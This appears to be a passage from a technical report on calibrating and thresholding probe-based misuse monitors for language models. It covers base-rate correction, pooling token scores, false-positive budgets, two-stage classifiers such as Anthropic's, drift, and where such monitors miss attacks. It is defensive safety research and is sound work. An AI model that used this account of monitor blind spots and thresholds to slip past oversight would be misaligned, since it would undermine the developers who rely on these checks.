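With balanced training data, the last term is zero, so the shift is −9.2 for a text base rate of one in 10,000 and −13.8 for a token base rate of one in a million. A score of 5, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3% in training, becomes −4.2 (1.5%) for a text and −8.8 (0.015%) for a token.

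The shift of −13.8 assumes that half of the training tokens were positive. The share is far lower when a developer balances texts and then trains on token labels. If 1% of the tokens in positive texts are positive, only 0.5% of all training tokens are, and the shift is −8.5. Weights in the training loss also change the shift, because giving positive tokens ten times the weight affects the fit in the same way as including ten times as many of them.

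King and Zeng also describe weighting the training examples to match the real base rate, instead of shifting the constant. Each positive text would then count one ten-thousandth as much as a benign one. Weighting can work better when the sample is large and the model has the wrong form, as a linear probe may well have.

### When the correction fails

Saerens and colleagues assume that the class proportions change but the mix of cases within each class stays the same. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift. It differs from covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each class given the input does not. The formula above needs a slightly weaker assumption, since it still works if $f_1$ and $f_0$ both change but their ratio does not.

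The way a developer collects the data can break the assumption. King and Zeng describe comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. The two groups also differ in whether they sought medical care, so the model partly learns who goes to hospital. A probe trained on attacks by professional red-teamers and on ordinary chats has a similar problem, which changing $b$ won't fix.

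Tokens can violate the assumption even when texts satisfy it. If half the texts are harmful and 1% of the tokens in harmful texts are positive, about half of the harmless tokens come from harmful texts. In deployment, only about one harmless token in 10,000 does. Because a token's activations reflect the text before it, the distribution of activations among harmless tokens also changes. Suppose an activation makes it obvious that the text is harmful but reveals nothing about whether the token is. The token then has a 1% chance of being positive however rare harmful texts are, so its score needs no adjustment, but the formula would subtract 8.5.

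The distribution of a pooled score depends on text length, so the ratio $f_1/f_0$ for sequence scores changes if deployed texts are longer than training texts, even if the distribution of tokens is the same.

The order of correction and pooling also matters. Adding a constant to every token score adds the same constant to the mean or maximum. Correcting the tokens by −13.8 before pooling therefore lowers the sequence score by 13.8, when the correct reduction for the base rate of texts is 9.2. This makes the odds 100 times too low. Noisy-or overestimates the probability instead. If each token in a 1,000-token text has the average probability of one in a million, the text gets a probability of about 0.1%, which is ten times the base rate of texts. This happens because the formula counts the ten positive tokens of a harmful text as ten separate chances of a harmful text. It is safer to pool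 first and then correct the sequence score with the base rate of texts.

### When the base rate is unknown

A developer rarely knows the base rate in live traffic, so *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) corrects scores with the true base rate only to give other methods an upper reference point. Saerens and colleagues estimate the base rate from unlabeled data with expectation-maximisation (EM). EM starts from the training base rate, corrects every score with the current estimate, takes the average corrected probability as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles.

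One test of EM used artificial data and a classifier trained on balanced classes. When the true base rate was 10%, EM's estimate averaged 14.7%. Correcting the scores with EM's estimates still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true base rate. But EM depends heavily on good probabilities. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that EM is only sure to find the true base rate if the classifier is fully calibrated, and *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that EM can do harm when calibration leaves a systematic bias.

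An older method works backwards from the share of cases that a classifier flags. If a monitor has a detection rate $d$ and a sequence-level false-positive rate $R$, and it flags a share $F$ of traffic, the base rate is

$$\pi'=\frac{F-R}{d-R}.$$

Suppose that $d=90\%$, $R=1\%$ and the true base rate is one in 10,000. The formula gives about 12 in 10,000 if the false-positive rate in live traffic is really 1.1%, and a negative number if it is really 0.9%. Such methods work much better for base rates of 10% or 20% than for the low base rates in misuse monitoring, where a developer will probably have to label a sample of traffic.

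### Adding up evidence that repeats itself

If tokens were independent within each class, a text's log-odds would be the base-rate term plus the sum of its token scores, provided the scores came from a probe trained on balanced data with copied labels. Naive Bayes, a classic method for classifying documents, adds up the evidence from words in the same way.

The sum grows with every token, even if the token adds no new information. Bennett gives evidence in *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates* that naive Bayes probabilities approach 0 or 1 exponentially as documents get longer. *Improved Naive Bayes for Extremely Skewed Misclassification Costs* adds that such a classifier can still be surprisingly accurate, so its classifications give little indication that its probabilities are wrong.

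Suppose each of 1,000 tokens has a log-odds score of 0.05, which is a probability of only 51%. The scores add up to 50. Subtracting 9.2 for the base rate leaves log-odds of 40.8, which would make the text almost certainly harmful.

If benign and positive scores are normal with the same variance, every pair of tokens has the same correlation, and every token in a positive text has the same increase in its mean, then the evidence from a text is its mean token score times the effective sample size, not the number of tokens. With an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size of a 1,000-token text is about 20, so the text adds 0.98 to the log-odds instead of 50, and its probability of being positive is 0.03%.

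A plain mean errs in the other direction, because it counts the whole text as one token.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

The right multiplier is hard to derive for real text, but a developer can estimate it from labeled data. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the sequence scores $S$ of texts that played no part in training:

$$p=\sigma(\alpha S+\beta).$$

The slope $\alpha$ corrects scores that are too extreme or not extreme enough, and the constant $\beta$ moves them all up or down. In the example above, reading a text's mean token score of 0.2 as a logit gives a probability of 55%. The true probability on balanced texts is 98%, so Platt scaling would find a slope of about 20.

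Isotonic regression requires only that the probability never fall as the score rises, whereas Platt scaling assumes a logistic curve. It sorts the texts by score and averages the labels of neighbours that are in the wrong order. If six texts have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 in order of score, it averages the middle two, giving fitted probabilities of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but it needs more data than Platt scaling because it easily overfits a small sample.

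Both methods should be refitted on the pooled score. A calibrator fitted on tokens estimates how often a token with a given score is positive, not how often a text is. In the example, the token scores were already calibrated, so Platt scaling on tokens would give a slope of 1, but the text needs a slope of 20. A single slope may not suit texts of all lengths. With an intraclass correlation of 0.001, the effective sample size is 91 for a text of 100 tokens and 909 for one of 10,000, so each range of lengths would need its own fit.

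At a base rate of one in 10,000, a random sample would need a million texts to contain 100 harmful ones, so it is more practical to calibrate on a set with many harmful texts and then apply the prior correction. This can go badly wrong with isotonic regression, because a fitted probability of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds and stays at 1 after any shift. If a calibration set has 100 benign texts and none reaches the top group of scores, isotonic regression assigns that group a probability of 1. Up to 3% of benign traffic could still score that high, and at 3%, only about one in 300 texts in the group would be harmful.

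### How many alarms are real

Base rates matter even for a monitor that never reports a probability, because they determine what share of its alarms are real. This share is called the precision:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi' d}{\pi' d+(1-\pi')R}.$$

In a million texts with 100 positives, a monitor that detects 90% of positives raises 90 real alarms. At a sequence-level false-positive rate of 1%, it also raises 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it raises about 500 false alarms, and about 15% of its alarms are real. The table shows the precision for other base rates, also with 90% detection.

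| Base rate of positive texts | False-positive rate 1% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 94.8% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 64.3% | 90.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 15.3% | 47.4% |

A monitor can therefore have a precision of 99% on balanced test data and below 1% in deployment, with the same detection and false-positive rates. At a 1% false-positive rate, catching every positive text instead of 90% would only raise the precision from 0.89% to 0.99%. With detection still at 90%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half of the alarms to be real.

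Precision also depends on whether the probe flags tokens or texts. If one token in a million is positive, and the probe detects 90% of positive tokens with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only 0.09% of flagged tokens are positive. This is a tenth of the precision for texts, even though the false-positive rate is also a tenth of the 1% for texts.

Low precision matters less for the first stage of a two-stage monitor. At a 1% false-positive rate, 0.9% of the texts that the first stage flags are positive, about 90 times the original base rate. If the second stage also has 90% detection and a 1% false-positive rate on these texts, about 45% of the final alarms are real. This estimate is optimistic, because benign texts that mislead the first classifier are more likely than other benign texts to mislead the second.

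### Probe calibration under shift

Two studies from 2026 measured how well calibrated a probe's probabilities remain on new kinds of data. Both report the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by probability, take the gap between the average prediction and the actual frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

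In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four language models to detect wrong answers to medical exam questions. They had Claude rewrite 500 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. They trained the probes only on textbook style and tested them on held-out questions in all four. The probes' ranking of answers held up fairly well, with AUROC falling from an average of 0.78 on textbook style to about 0.68 on the others.

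The probabilities were much worse. The table shows the calibration error, averaged over the four models.

| Style | Raw | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

Platt scaling removed more than half of the error, but it brought only one of the 16 combinations of model and style below 0.05, the usual standard for good calibration. Mishra and colleagues suggest that isotonic regression overfitted the small calibration sets. That can't be the whole explanation, because isotonic regression did almost as well as Platt scaling on textbook style, where the sets were no larger.

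Half of the answers were wrong in every style, so the base rate was constant and prior correction would have had no effect. The scores within each class shifted between styles. For Llama-3-8B, the cutoff that best separated right from wrong answers was 0.64 for textbook style, 0.97 for patient style, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial style. Mishra and colleagues chose these cutoffs on the test data, so some of the variation is noise, but noise probably doesn't explain a range from 0.04 to 1.00.

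In the second study, the base rate changed as well. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, trained probes on models that answer questions about video, to estimate whether the frames shown so far contain the evidence needed to answer. The calibration error was 0.10, 0.14 and 0.14 on three evaluations that used the same kind of data as training. They then applied a probe, unchanged, to an external benchmark in which 13.1% of video windows contained the evidence, compared with 68.8% in the probe's training data.

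The calibration error rose to 0.81. The probe classified 99.3% of the windows as ready, so its accuracy was 13.8%, although its AUROC was still 0.75. The average predicted probability was 0.94 and the base rate was 0.13, and the gap between them accounts for the whole calibration error.

The change in base rate explains only part of this. Adjusting for a drop from 68.8% to 13.1% shifts the log-odds by −2.7, which lowers a probability of 0.94 to 0.51, still far above 0.13. The scores within the classes must have changed too, as they did in the medical study.

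Ben-Ami and colleagues argue that two common repairs can't fix the problem without labels. Methods that estimate the new base rate from the share of positive predictions rely on the threshold that has failed, and when nearly every window is above it, that share carries almost no information. Temperature scaling divides all logits by a positive constant, so a logit above 0 stays above 0 and no verdict at a probability threshold of 0.5 changes. Saerens and colleagues' EM method avoids the first objection because it uses probabilities instead of verdicts, but it requires calibration, which this probe had lost.

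Refitting only the constant in Platt scaling on eight labeled videos greatly improved accuracy, to 86.5%. This stopped the probe from labeling everything "ready", but always answering "not ready" would have scored 86.9%, so the probe's predictions were still not useful by this measure. On five other datasets, where half of the windows were positive and the threshold was already nearly right, refitting on eight videos slightly reduced accuracy.

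A developer who knows the base rate can correct a threshold without labels if the scores rank examples well. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small language model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. The difference between its logits for "yes" and "no" still ranked the conclusions well, with an AUROC of 0.89. Fitting a new threshold to this difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and Platt scaling did no better. Setting the threshold at the median, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid, also gave 81%. For a misuse monitor, if 0.01% of traffic were misuse, the equivalent would be to flag the highest-scoring 0.01%, but even a probe with a high AUROC may rank few of the actual misuse cases that high.

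### When a monitor needs probabilities

Many monitors don't need probabilities. If a monitor only has to block texts at a fixed false-positive rate, send the highest-scoring 1% to a second classifier, or rank cases for a reviewer, the raw sequence score is enough. Prior correction and Platt scaling with a positive slope wouldn't help, since neither changes the order of the scores.

Probabilities matter when someone combines the score with other information, such as a user's history or another monitor's output, or when a reviewer acts on the number. They also matter for estimating how much misuse there is, and for decisions where an error is more serious in some cases than in others.

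If the costs of errors are known, the probe should raise an alarm when the odds of harm exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. If a miss is 1,000 times as costly as a false alarm, the corrected score has to exceed −6.9. With a base rate of one in 10,000, the calibrated score on balanced data then has to exceed 2.3. If the base rate is really one in 1,000, that cutoff should be 0. *Raising the Baseline for High-Precision Text Classifiers* points out that costs and accurate probabilities are both hard to obtain in practice, and that limiting the false-positive rate or requiring a minimum precision is often more convenient. Only the limit on false positives can be checked without knowing the base rate.

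## Setting the threshold on whole sequences

A developer who wants at most 0.1% of benign conversations to raise an alarm can measure that rate directly, without converting a token-level rate or correcting for length. The steps are:

1. Choose the unit that bears the cost of an alarm, and a budget for the share of benign units that may raise one.
2. Collect benign units with the lengths and topics of live traffic.
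3. Run the complete monitor on each unit, including any smoothing, and record the highest score.
4. Set the threshold at the matching quantile of these highest scores.
5. Count the alarms on benign units from users or documents that played no part in the earlier steps.

This works however strongly the tokens depend on each other, because that dependence already affects the highest scores.

### The unit and its budget

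The unit for setting the threshold depends on what an alarm does. If an alarm blocks one response, the unit is the response. If it ends the conversation, the unit is the conversation. If it leads to a suspension, the unit is the account's activity over a period, such as a month.

A false-positive rate that is small per response can be large per conversation or account. At 1% per response, a conversation with 20 independent responses has a $1-0.99^{20}\approx 18\%$ chance of at least one false alarm. To keep the rate at 1% per conversation, the rate per response would have to be about 0.05%. At 0.1% per response, an account with 300 independent responses a month has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm that month. In practice, false alarms cluster in certain conversations and accounts, so the true rates are probably lower. The developer can measure them only by recording the highest score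 for each whole conversation or account.

The same method works for rules that require more than one alarm. Suppose a company reviews an account only after two of the account's conversations raise alarms. An account meets this condition exactly when its second-highest conversation score exceeds the threshold, so the developer records that score for each account instead of the highest.

The limit on false alarms may depend on the number of reviewers available as well as on the harm to users. With a million conversations a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false alarms. Reviewing them at five minutes each would occupy ten people full time.

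Several probes that can each raise an alarm should share one false-positive budget. Five probes that each flag 0.1% of benign conversations could together flag up to 0.5%. *ByteMark* (2026) has a similar problem with watermarks, because its detector tries several ways of splitting a text into tokens. It takes the highest score for each benign text and sets one threshold on those scores. A developer could do the same with probes, but would first have to put their scores on a common scale if the scales differ.

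### Benign sequences that resemble live traffic

The false-alarm rate depends on the mix of topics, because a few topics can cause most of the false alarms. Suppose a monitor flags 0.8% of benign conversations about computer security and 0.02% of all other benign conversations. If security makes up 10% of benign traffic, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.098%. If that share doubles, the rate rises to 0.176%, even with the same probe and threshold.

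The thresholds that Kramár and colleagues chose on short prompts were too low for very long ones, so the calibration data should include every length the monitor will process. If the monitor has a separate threshold for each range of lengths, the steps apply to each range separately.

Live traffic has the right lengths and topics, and nearly all of it is benign. The few harmful conversations still affect the threshold because they tend to score highest. If one conversation in 2,000 is harmful and all the harmful ones score in the top 0.1%, they make up half of that group. A threshold set to flag the top 0.1% would then flag only 0.05% of benign conversations and miss attacks that the budget allows the monitor to catch.

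Reviewers can fix this by reading only the highest-scoring conversations, perhaps 50 out of 10,000, and removing the harmful ones. They should keep conversations that are merely suspicious, since those are the false alarms that the threshold has to allow for. Filtering the whole set with another classifier risks removing the benign conversations that are hardest to classify.

### From highest scores to a threshold

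Let $\beta$ be the budget, and let $S_{(1)}\le\dots\le S_{(m)}$ be the highest scores of $m$ benign sequences in ascending order. The threshold is

$$\tau=S_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil(1-\beta)(m+1)\rceil,$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds $\tau$. With 9,999 sequences and a budget of 0.1%, $k$ is 9,990, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. A new benign sequence from the same source then has at most a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm, by the same argument about ranks as for conformal thresholds.

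Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, tested this on a monitor that checks text for watermarks as it is generated. Its score adds up evidence after each of 700 tokens. A general inequality guarantees that unwatermarked text has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a score of 20, so 20 is a safe threshold. Ding and colleagues instead simulated 4,999 unwatermarked sequences, took the highest score in each, and used the 4,750th lowest of these as the threshold. For three versions of the score, this gave thresholds between 9.4 and 9.9.

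They then checked the thresholds on sets of 500 unwatermarked texts, some by people and some by a language model. The false-positive rates ranged from 3.0% to 6.0%, compared with 1.0% to 3.2% at a threshold of 20. The lower thresholds reduced the average time to detect a watermark by 11% to 18%. Simulation was possible because the scores of unwatermarked text have a known distribution. A probe's scores on benign text have no known distribution, so its developer has to collect real benign text.

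A Bonferroni correction usually gives a stricter threshold than necessary. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026) applies one to the 16,136 windows that its detector searches in a DNA sequence, but these windows behave like only about 840 independent tests. The false-positive rates per sequence were 5.4 and 9.5 times lower than the target for the two models tested.

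The threshold has to be set on scores from the monitor as deployed. If the deployed monitor smooths its scores, a threshold chosen on unsmoothed scores will usually be much too high. If it checks every tenth token, the developer should record the highest score over those checks only. Running the real system also exposes faults in the software around the probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure had created effective jailbreaks during development.

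Tied scores can make a quantile unreliable. In one of Ding and colleagues' simulations, a cautious detector's highest score in each series was the same for 98% of benign series. Targets of 5% and 10% therefore gave the same threshold, and the actual rate was 1.6% for both. A probe could have this problem if its developer saves rounded probabilities. Many benign conversations may then have a highest score of 1.00, and if the threshold is also 1.00, no score can exceed it. Saving logits at full precision avoids most ties.

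### Why the sample size is the number of sequences

Three thousand conversations of 1,000 tokens each contain three million tokens but only 3,000 highest scores, one per conversation. Each conversation either raises an alarm or doesn't, so it counts as one trial however long it is.

Suppose that none of the 3,000 sequences raises an alarm. If the true rate were $R$, this would happen with probability $(1-R)^{3000}$, which is 5% when $R$ is 0.0998%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, when none of $m$ sequences raises an alarm, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about $3/m$. Using the number of tokens as $m$ would give a bound of 0.0001%, which is 1,000 times too low for conversations.

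Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, apply the same reasoning to attacks on a defence against memorised text. They tried eight times to extract each of 145 texts, and no attempt recovered half of a text's tokens. Because attempts on the same text are correlated, they count 145 trials rather than 1,160, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at 2.5% instead of 0.3%.

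A threshold at the exact quantile, like a conformal threshold, keeps to the false-positive budget only on average over calibration sets. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and set a threshold on each so that at most 5% of its benign examples exceeded it. The population false-positive rate was above 5% for about half of the thresholds, and choosing thresholds by cross-validation did no better.

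Their solution is to let fewer calibration sequences exceed the threshold. If $c$ of the $m$ sequences score above it, the probability that the true rate exceeds $\beta$ is at most

$$\sum_{j=0}^{c}\binom{m}{j}\beta^j(1-\beta)^{m-j}.$$

The developer picks the largest $c$ that keeps this sum below a chosen risk, such as 5%. For 10,000 sequences and a budget of 0.1%, the sum is 2.9% at $c=4$ and 6.7% at $c=5$. The threshold should therefore be the fifth-highest score, with four sequences above it.

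The table shows how much certainty different samples give at a rate of 0.1%. The last column gives the largest $c$ for a 5% risk.

| Benign sequences | Alarms at an observed rate of 0.1% | 95% interval for the true rate | Sequences allowed above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% | too few sequences |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.02% to 0.29% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% | 4 |
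| 30,000 | 30 | 0.07% to 0.14% | 20 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% | 83 |

Even with no sequences above the threshold, the rule needs at least 2,995 sequences for a budget of 0.1%, 299 for 1% and 59 for 5%. Small samples also limit which false-alarm rates are possible. *BioFirewall* (2026), a biosecurity screen, has 362 benign sequences in its main test set. Three false alarms give a rate of 0.83% and four give 1.10%, so no threshold gives exactly 1% on that set.

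All of these figures assume independent sequences, but conversations from the same user are likely to cover the same subjects. Suppose 3,000 conversations come from 300 users, ten each, and alarms within a user have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is $1+9\times0.3=3.7$, so the sample is equivalent to about 810 independent conversations. If there are no alarms, the upper bound on the alarm rate is then about 0.37% instead of 0.1%.

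*Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) handles grouped data by counting groups. Its calibration data consist of 16,384 generated texts in 512 groups, and its threshold is the highest score in any group. The paper puts the chance that a new group exceeds this threshold at no more than 1 in 513, rather than the 1 in 16,385 that counting individual texts would give.

### Checking the threshold on new users

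The calibration data can't provide an independent check of the threshold, because the developer chose it to fit them. *Information-Geometric Detection via Local SPD Structure Fields in the Time–Frequency Domain* uses three separate datasets for a signal detector: one to set the threshold, one to measure the resulting false-alarm rate, and one containing real targets to measure detection.

The calibration and check sets should be split by user or by document. If a pesticide chemist has conversations in both, the threshold will already be fitted to that person's vocabulary, and the probe will appear to perform better than it would on new users. The probe's training data should be kept separate in the same way. Prompts padded with the same code repository should also go in the same set.

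To confirm with 95% confidence that a monitor's alarm rate is below 0.1%, a developer can allow at most four alarms in a check on 10,000 independent conversations. A monitor with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass this check only 44% of the time. With 30,000 conversations, the developer can allow up to 20 alarms, and the same monitor would pass 92% of the time. It therefore makes sense to use more data for the check than for calibration. If the check fails and the developer raises the threshold, they need new data to confirm the new threshold.

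If the check set has several conversations per user, the developer can estimate the uncertainty with a cluster bootstrap. The developer draws users at random with replacement, keeps each user's conversations together, recalculates the false-positive rate, and repeats this a few thousand times. *BioFirewall* uses this method on a smaller set of 200 sequences from 143 groups of related sequences. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its detection rate is 63%, with a 95% interval from 45% to 98%. Only 100 of the sequences are benign, so the threshold depends on one or two of them. Zhang and colleagues point out that a bootstrap doesn't help when there are no alarms, because every resample also gives a rate of zero.

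### Thresholds in Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For the first two, Anthropic set the thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. For the third, it set the second stage's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat when that stage runs alone. The paper doesn't give a calibration target for the fourth system, whose first stage is a linear probe.

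| System | Queries refused in production | Compute, relative to the first system | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 0.073% | 100% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150% | 0.0089 |
| Two stages, both language models | 0.036% | 27.8% | 0.0088 |
| Two stages, probe first | 0.050% | 3.5% | 0.0051 |

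The first three systems refused less often in production than the 0.1% target set on WildChat, so their thresholds were higher than a 0.1% refusal rate in production required. Calibrating on production traffic would have allowed lower thresholds and probably caught more attacks.

The figures for the fourth system come from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in which the classifiers scored live traffic without blocking anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Some of those queries may have been harmful, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. If refusals were independent, a person who sends 20 queries would have about a 1% chance of being refused at least once.

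Anthropic compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that an earlier paper reported for the first generation of these classifiers. But Anthropic's own implementation of the first-generation design had a rate of only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The final system's clearest gain is in compute. It also has the lowest vulnerability rate, but testers found only one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Even if the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would run from 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rates of all the other systems.

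### Budgets for two stages

A two-stage monitor's refusal rate on benign traffic is the share the first stage escalates multiplied by the share of escalated traffic the second stage refuses. In the final Anthropic system, the first stage escalated 5.5% of benign traffic and the second refused 0.9% of that, so the system refused about 0.05% overall. The first stage could therefore flag about a hundred times as much benign traffic as the whole system refused.

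Detection is the main constraint on the first-stage threshold, because the second stage only checks text that the first stage flags. If the first stage catches 80% of attacks, the system can't catch more than 80%, however good the second stage is. For the system with two language models, Anthropic therefore set the first-stage threshold using attacks instead of benign text, choosing one that flagged the vast majority of its red-team examples. This threshold escalated about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

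Compute then mostly determines the first stage's budget. In that system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second. Running the first on everything and the second on 10% of traffic takes $0.33+0.10=0.43$ times as much compute as running the second on everything, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. A probe uses almost no compute, so using one as the first stage and escalating 5.5% of traffic takes only about 0.055 on the same scale. This is about an eighth of 0.43, which agrees with the roughly eightfold saving that Anthropic reports.

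To set the second threshold, the developer runs both stages on the benign set. If 550 of 10,000 sequences reach the second stage, only those 550 can raise a final alarm, but the sample size is still 10,000. For a budget of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest final score among the 550. The developer should use the same score that the system compares with the threshold. In Anthropic's final system, that score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the second classifier's.

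If the developer later lowers the first threshold to catch more attacks, more benign sequences will reach the second stage, and the developer will need to recheck the second threshold. The developer can limit this risk by calibrating the second stage as if it ran alone, as Anthropic did for the system with two language models. If the second stage alone would refuse 0.1% of benign traffic, adding a first stage can only reduce that rate.

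### Drift with content

Zhang and colleagues measured how the share of tokens above a fixed threshold changes with the content. Their probe flags tokens where a model is likely to be reciting memorised text, so that they can alter the model's activations there. They set the threshold so that 10% of tokens in the Pile, a large collection of varied text, scored above it, and then applied it to other material.

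| Text | Tokens above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Pile, held out | 10.1% |
| Instructions to a chatbot | 12.7% |
| Long texts (600 tokens) | 11.3% |
| Text with many names | 10.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 5.7% |
| Answers with many numbers | 3.8% |

The threshold was accurate on new text of the same kind, but the highest rate in the table is more than three times the lowest. The gap could be much larger at the strict thresholds that monitors need. If the scores are normally distributed and content changes only their mean, the shifts that move a 10% rate to 12.7% and 3.8% would move a rate of 0.001% to about 0.0018% and 0.0001%, a nearly twentyfold difference. Real scores may behave differently in the tails, so this is only an illustration, but it is a good reason to measure drift at the threshold the monitor will use.

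A token threshold can be unsuitable for sequences even when it is set on similar content. With a threshold set in the same way, the probe fired at least once in 78% of ordinary Pile texts while Pythia-2.8B generated 40 tokens. On mathematics problems, with a threshold set on similar problems, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B fired in all 166 answers of up to 160 tokens. Requiring the probe to fire on two tokens in a row lowered these rates to 50% and 84%. Such rates may be acceptable if the probe triggers small corrections to activations, but they would be far too high for a monitor that blocks responses.

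### When to recalibrate

A threshold applies to one combination of model, monitor and traffic. The developer should calibrate again after a change to any of these:

- the model, including fine-tuning or lower numerical precision, since either changes the activations;
- the system prompt or the format of the conversation;
- the sampling temperature or the maximum length of a response;
- the probe's weights, its layer, the smoothing or how often it checks for an alarm;
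- either stage of a two-stage monitor;
- the users, languages, topics or lengths in live traffic;
- what an alarm does, since this may change the unit or the budget.

Ding and colleagues likewise require a new set of reference sequences whenever the model, sampling method or maximum length changes. A new model may also need a retrained probe, because the old probe may not fit its activations.

The budget can change when a model becomes more capable. Anthropic's classifiers block some benign and low-risk requests, which it calls a "safety margin", to be surer of catching harmful ones. It made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, and again chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because of that model's stronger cyber abilities. The updated safeguards for Fable 5.1 caused fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than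 those of Claude Opus 5.

Between calibrations, the alarm rate in live traffic gives an early sign of drift. A monitor that flags 0.05% of a million conversations a week raises about 500 alarms. If conversations are independent, chance will rarely move the weekly count by more than 45. A jump to 600 could come from new benign traffic or a wave of attacks, so someone has to read a sample of the alarms before changing the threshold.

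### A full example

Suppose a company runs a programming assistant and wants to use a probe to end conversations in which the assistant helps with a cyberattack. A false alarm ends a whole conversation, so the company measures the false-alarm rate per conversation and caps it at 0.1%. The monitor smooths the probe's token scores with an exponential moving average, which starts at 0 and uses $\alpha=0.25$, and ends the conversation as soon as the average exceeds $\tau$.

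Here is how it scores a short stretch at the start of one benign conversation:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token score | −4 | −3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | −1 | −4 | −5 |
| Moving average | −1.00 | −1.50 | −0.63 | 1.03 | 2.02 | 1.27 | −0.05 | −1.29 |

The highest token score is 6, but the monitor compares the moving average with the threshold. If 2.02 is the highest average in the conversation, the company records 2.02.

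It collects one recent conversation from each of 40,000 users, none of whom contributed to the probe's training data. It uses 10,000 conversations for calibration and keeps 30,000 for the check. Reviewers read the highest-scoring conversations in both sets and replace any harmful ones with benign conversations drawn at random from other users. The ten highest scores in the calibration set are then

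7.9, 7.1, 6.8, 6.2, **5.9**, 5.6, 5.5, 5.3, 5.2, 5.1.

The simple quantile rule would put the threshold at about 5.1, the tenth-highest score, but there would be a nearly even chance that the true rate is above 0.1%. The company wants that risk below 5%, so it sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score, 5.9. In a separate set of 500 attacks, 425 score above 5.1 and 410 score above 5.9, so the higher threshold lowers the detection rate from 85% to 82%.

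In the check set, 14 of the 30,000 conversations score above the threshold of 5.9. The threshold passes because the limit is 20 alarms. The alarm rate is 0.047%, with a 95% interval from 0.026% to 0.078%.

The company then sorts the alarms by topic. Nine come from the 1,500 conversations about computer security, a rate of 0.6%, and five come from the other 28,500, a rate of 0.018%. Security now makes up 5% of traffic. If it grew to 20%, the overall rate would be about 0.13%, over the budget. The company could retrain the probe with more benign security conversations, including the nine that raised false alarms. The new probe would need a new threshold, and because those nine came from the check set, the company would have to confirm that threshold on conversations from other users.

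## Testing and reporting a deployed probe

A probe that never raises an alarm would pass a check on benign conversations, so a developer also has to measure how many real cases the monitor catches and whether it catches them in time. These measurements can hide a granularity mismatch if they use a different unit from the deployed decision.

### Metrics at the wrong unit

Suppose a benign test set has 900 responses of 200 tokens and 100 responses of 20,000 tokens. The long responses supply 92% of the tokens, so the token-level false-positive rate mostly reflects them. If the probe flags one token in every short response and none in the long ones, the token-level rate is 0.04%, but 90% of responses raise an alarm. Averaging each response's share of flagged tokens gives every response the same weight, but the result, 0.45%, still doesn't measure the share of responses that raise an alarm.

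Detection rates have the same problem. If one of ten harmful responses contains 910 positive tokens and the other nine contain 10 each, a probe that detects only those 910 tokens finds 91% of positive tokens but 10% of harmful responses.
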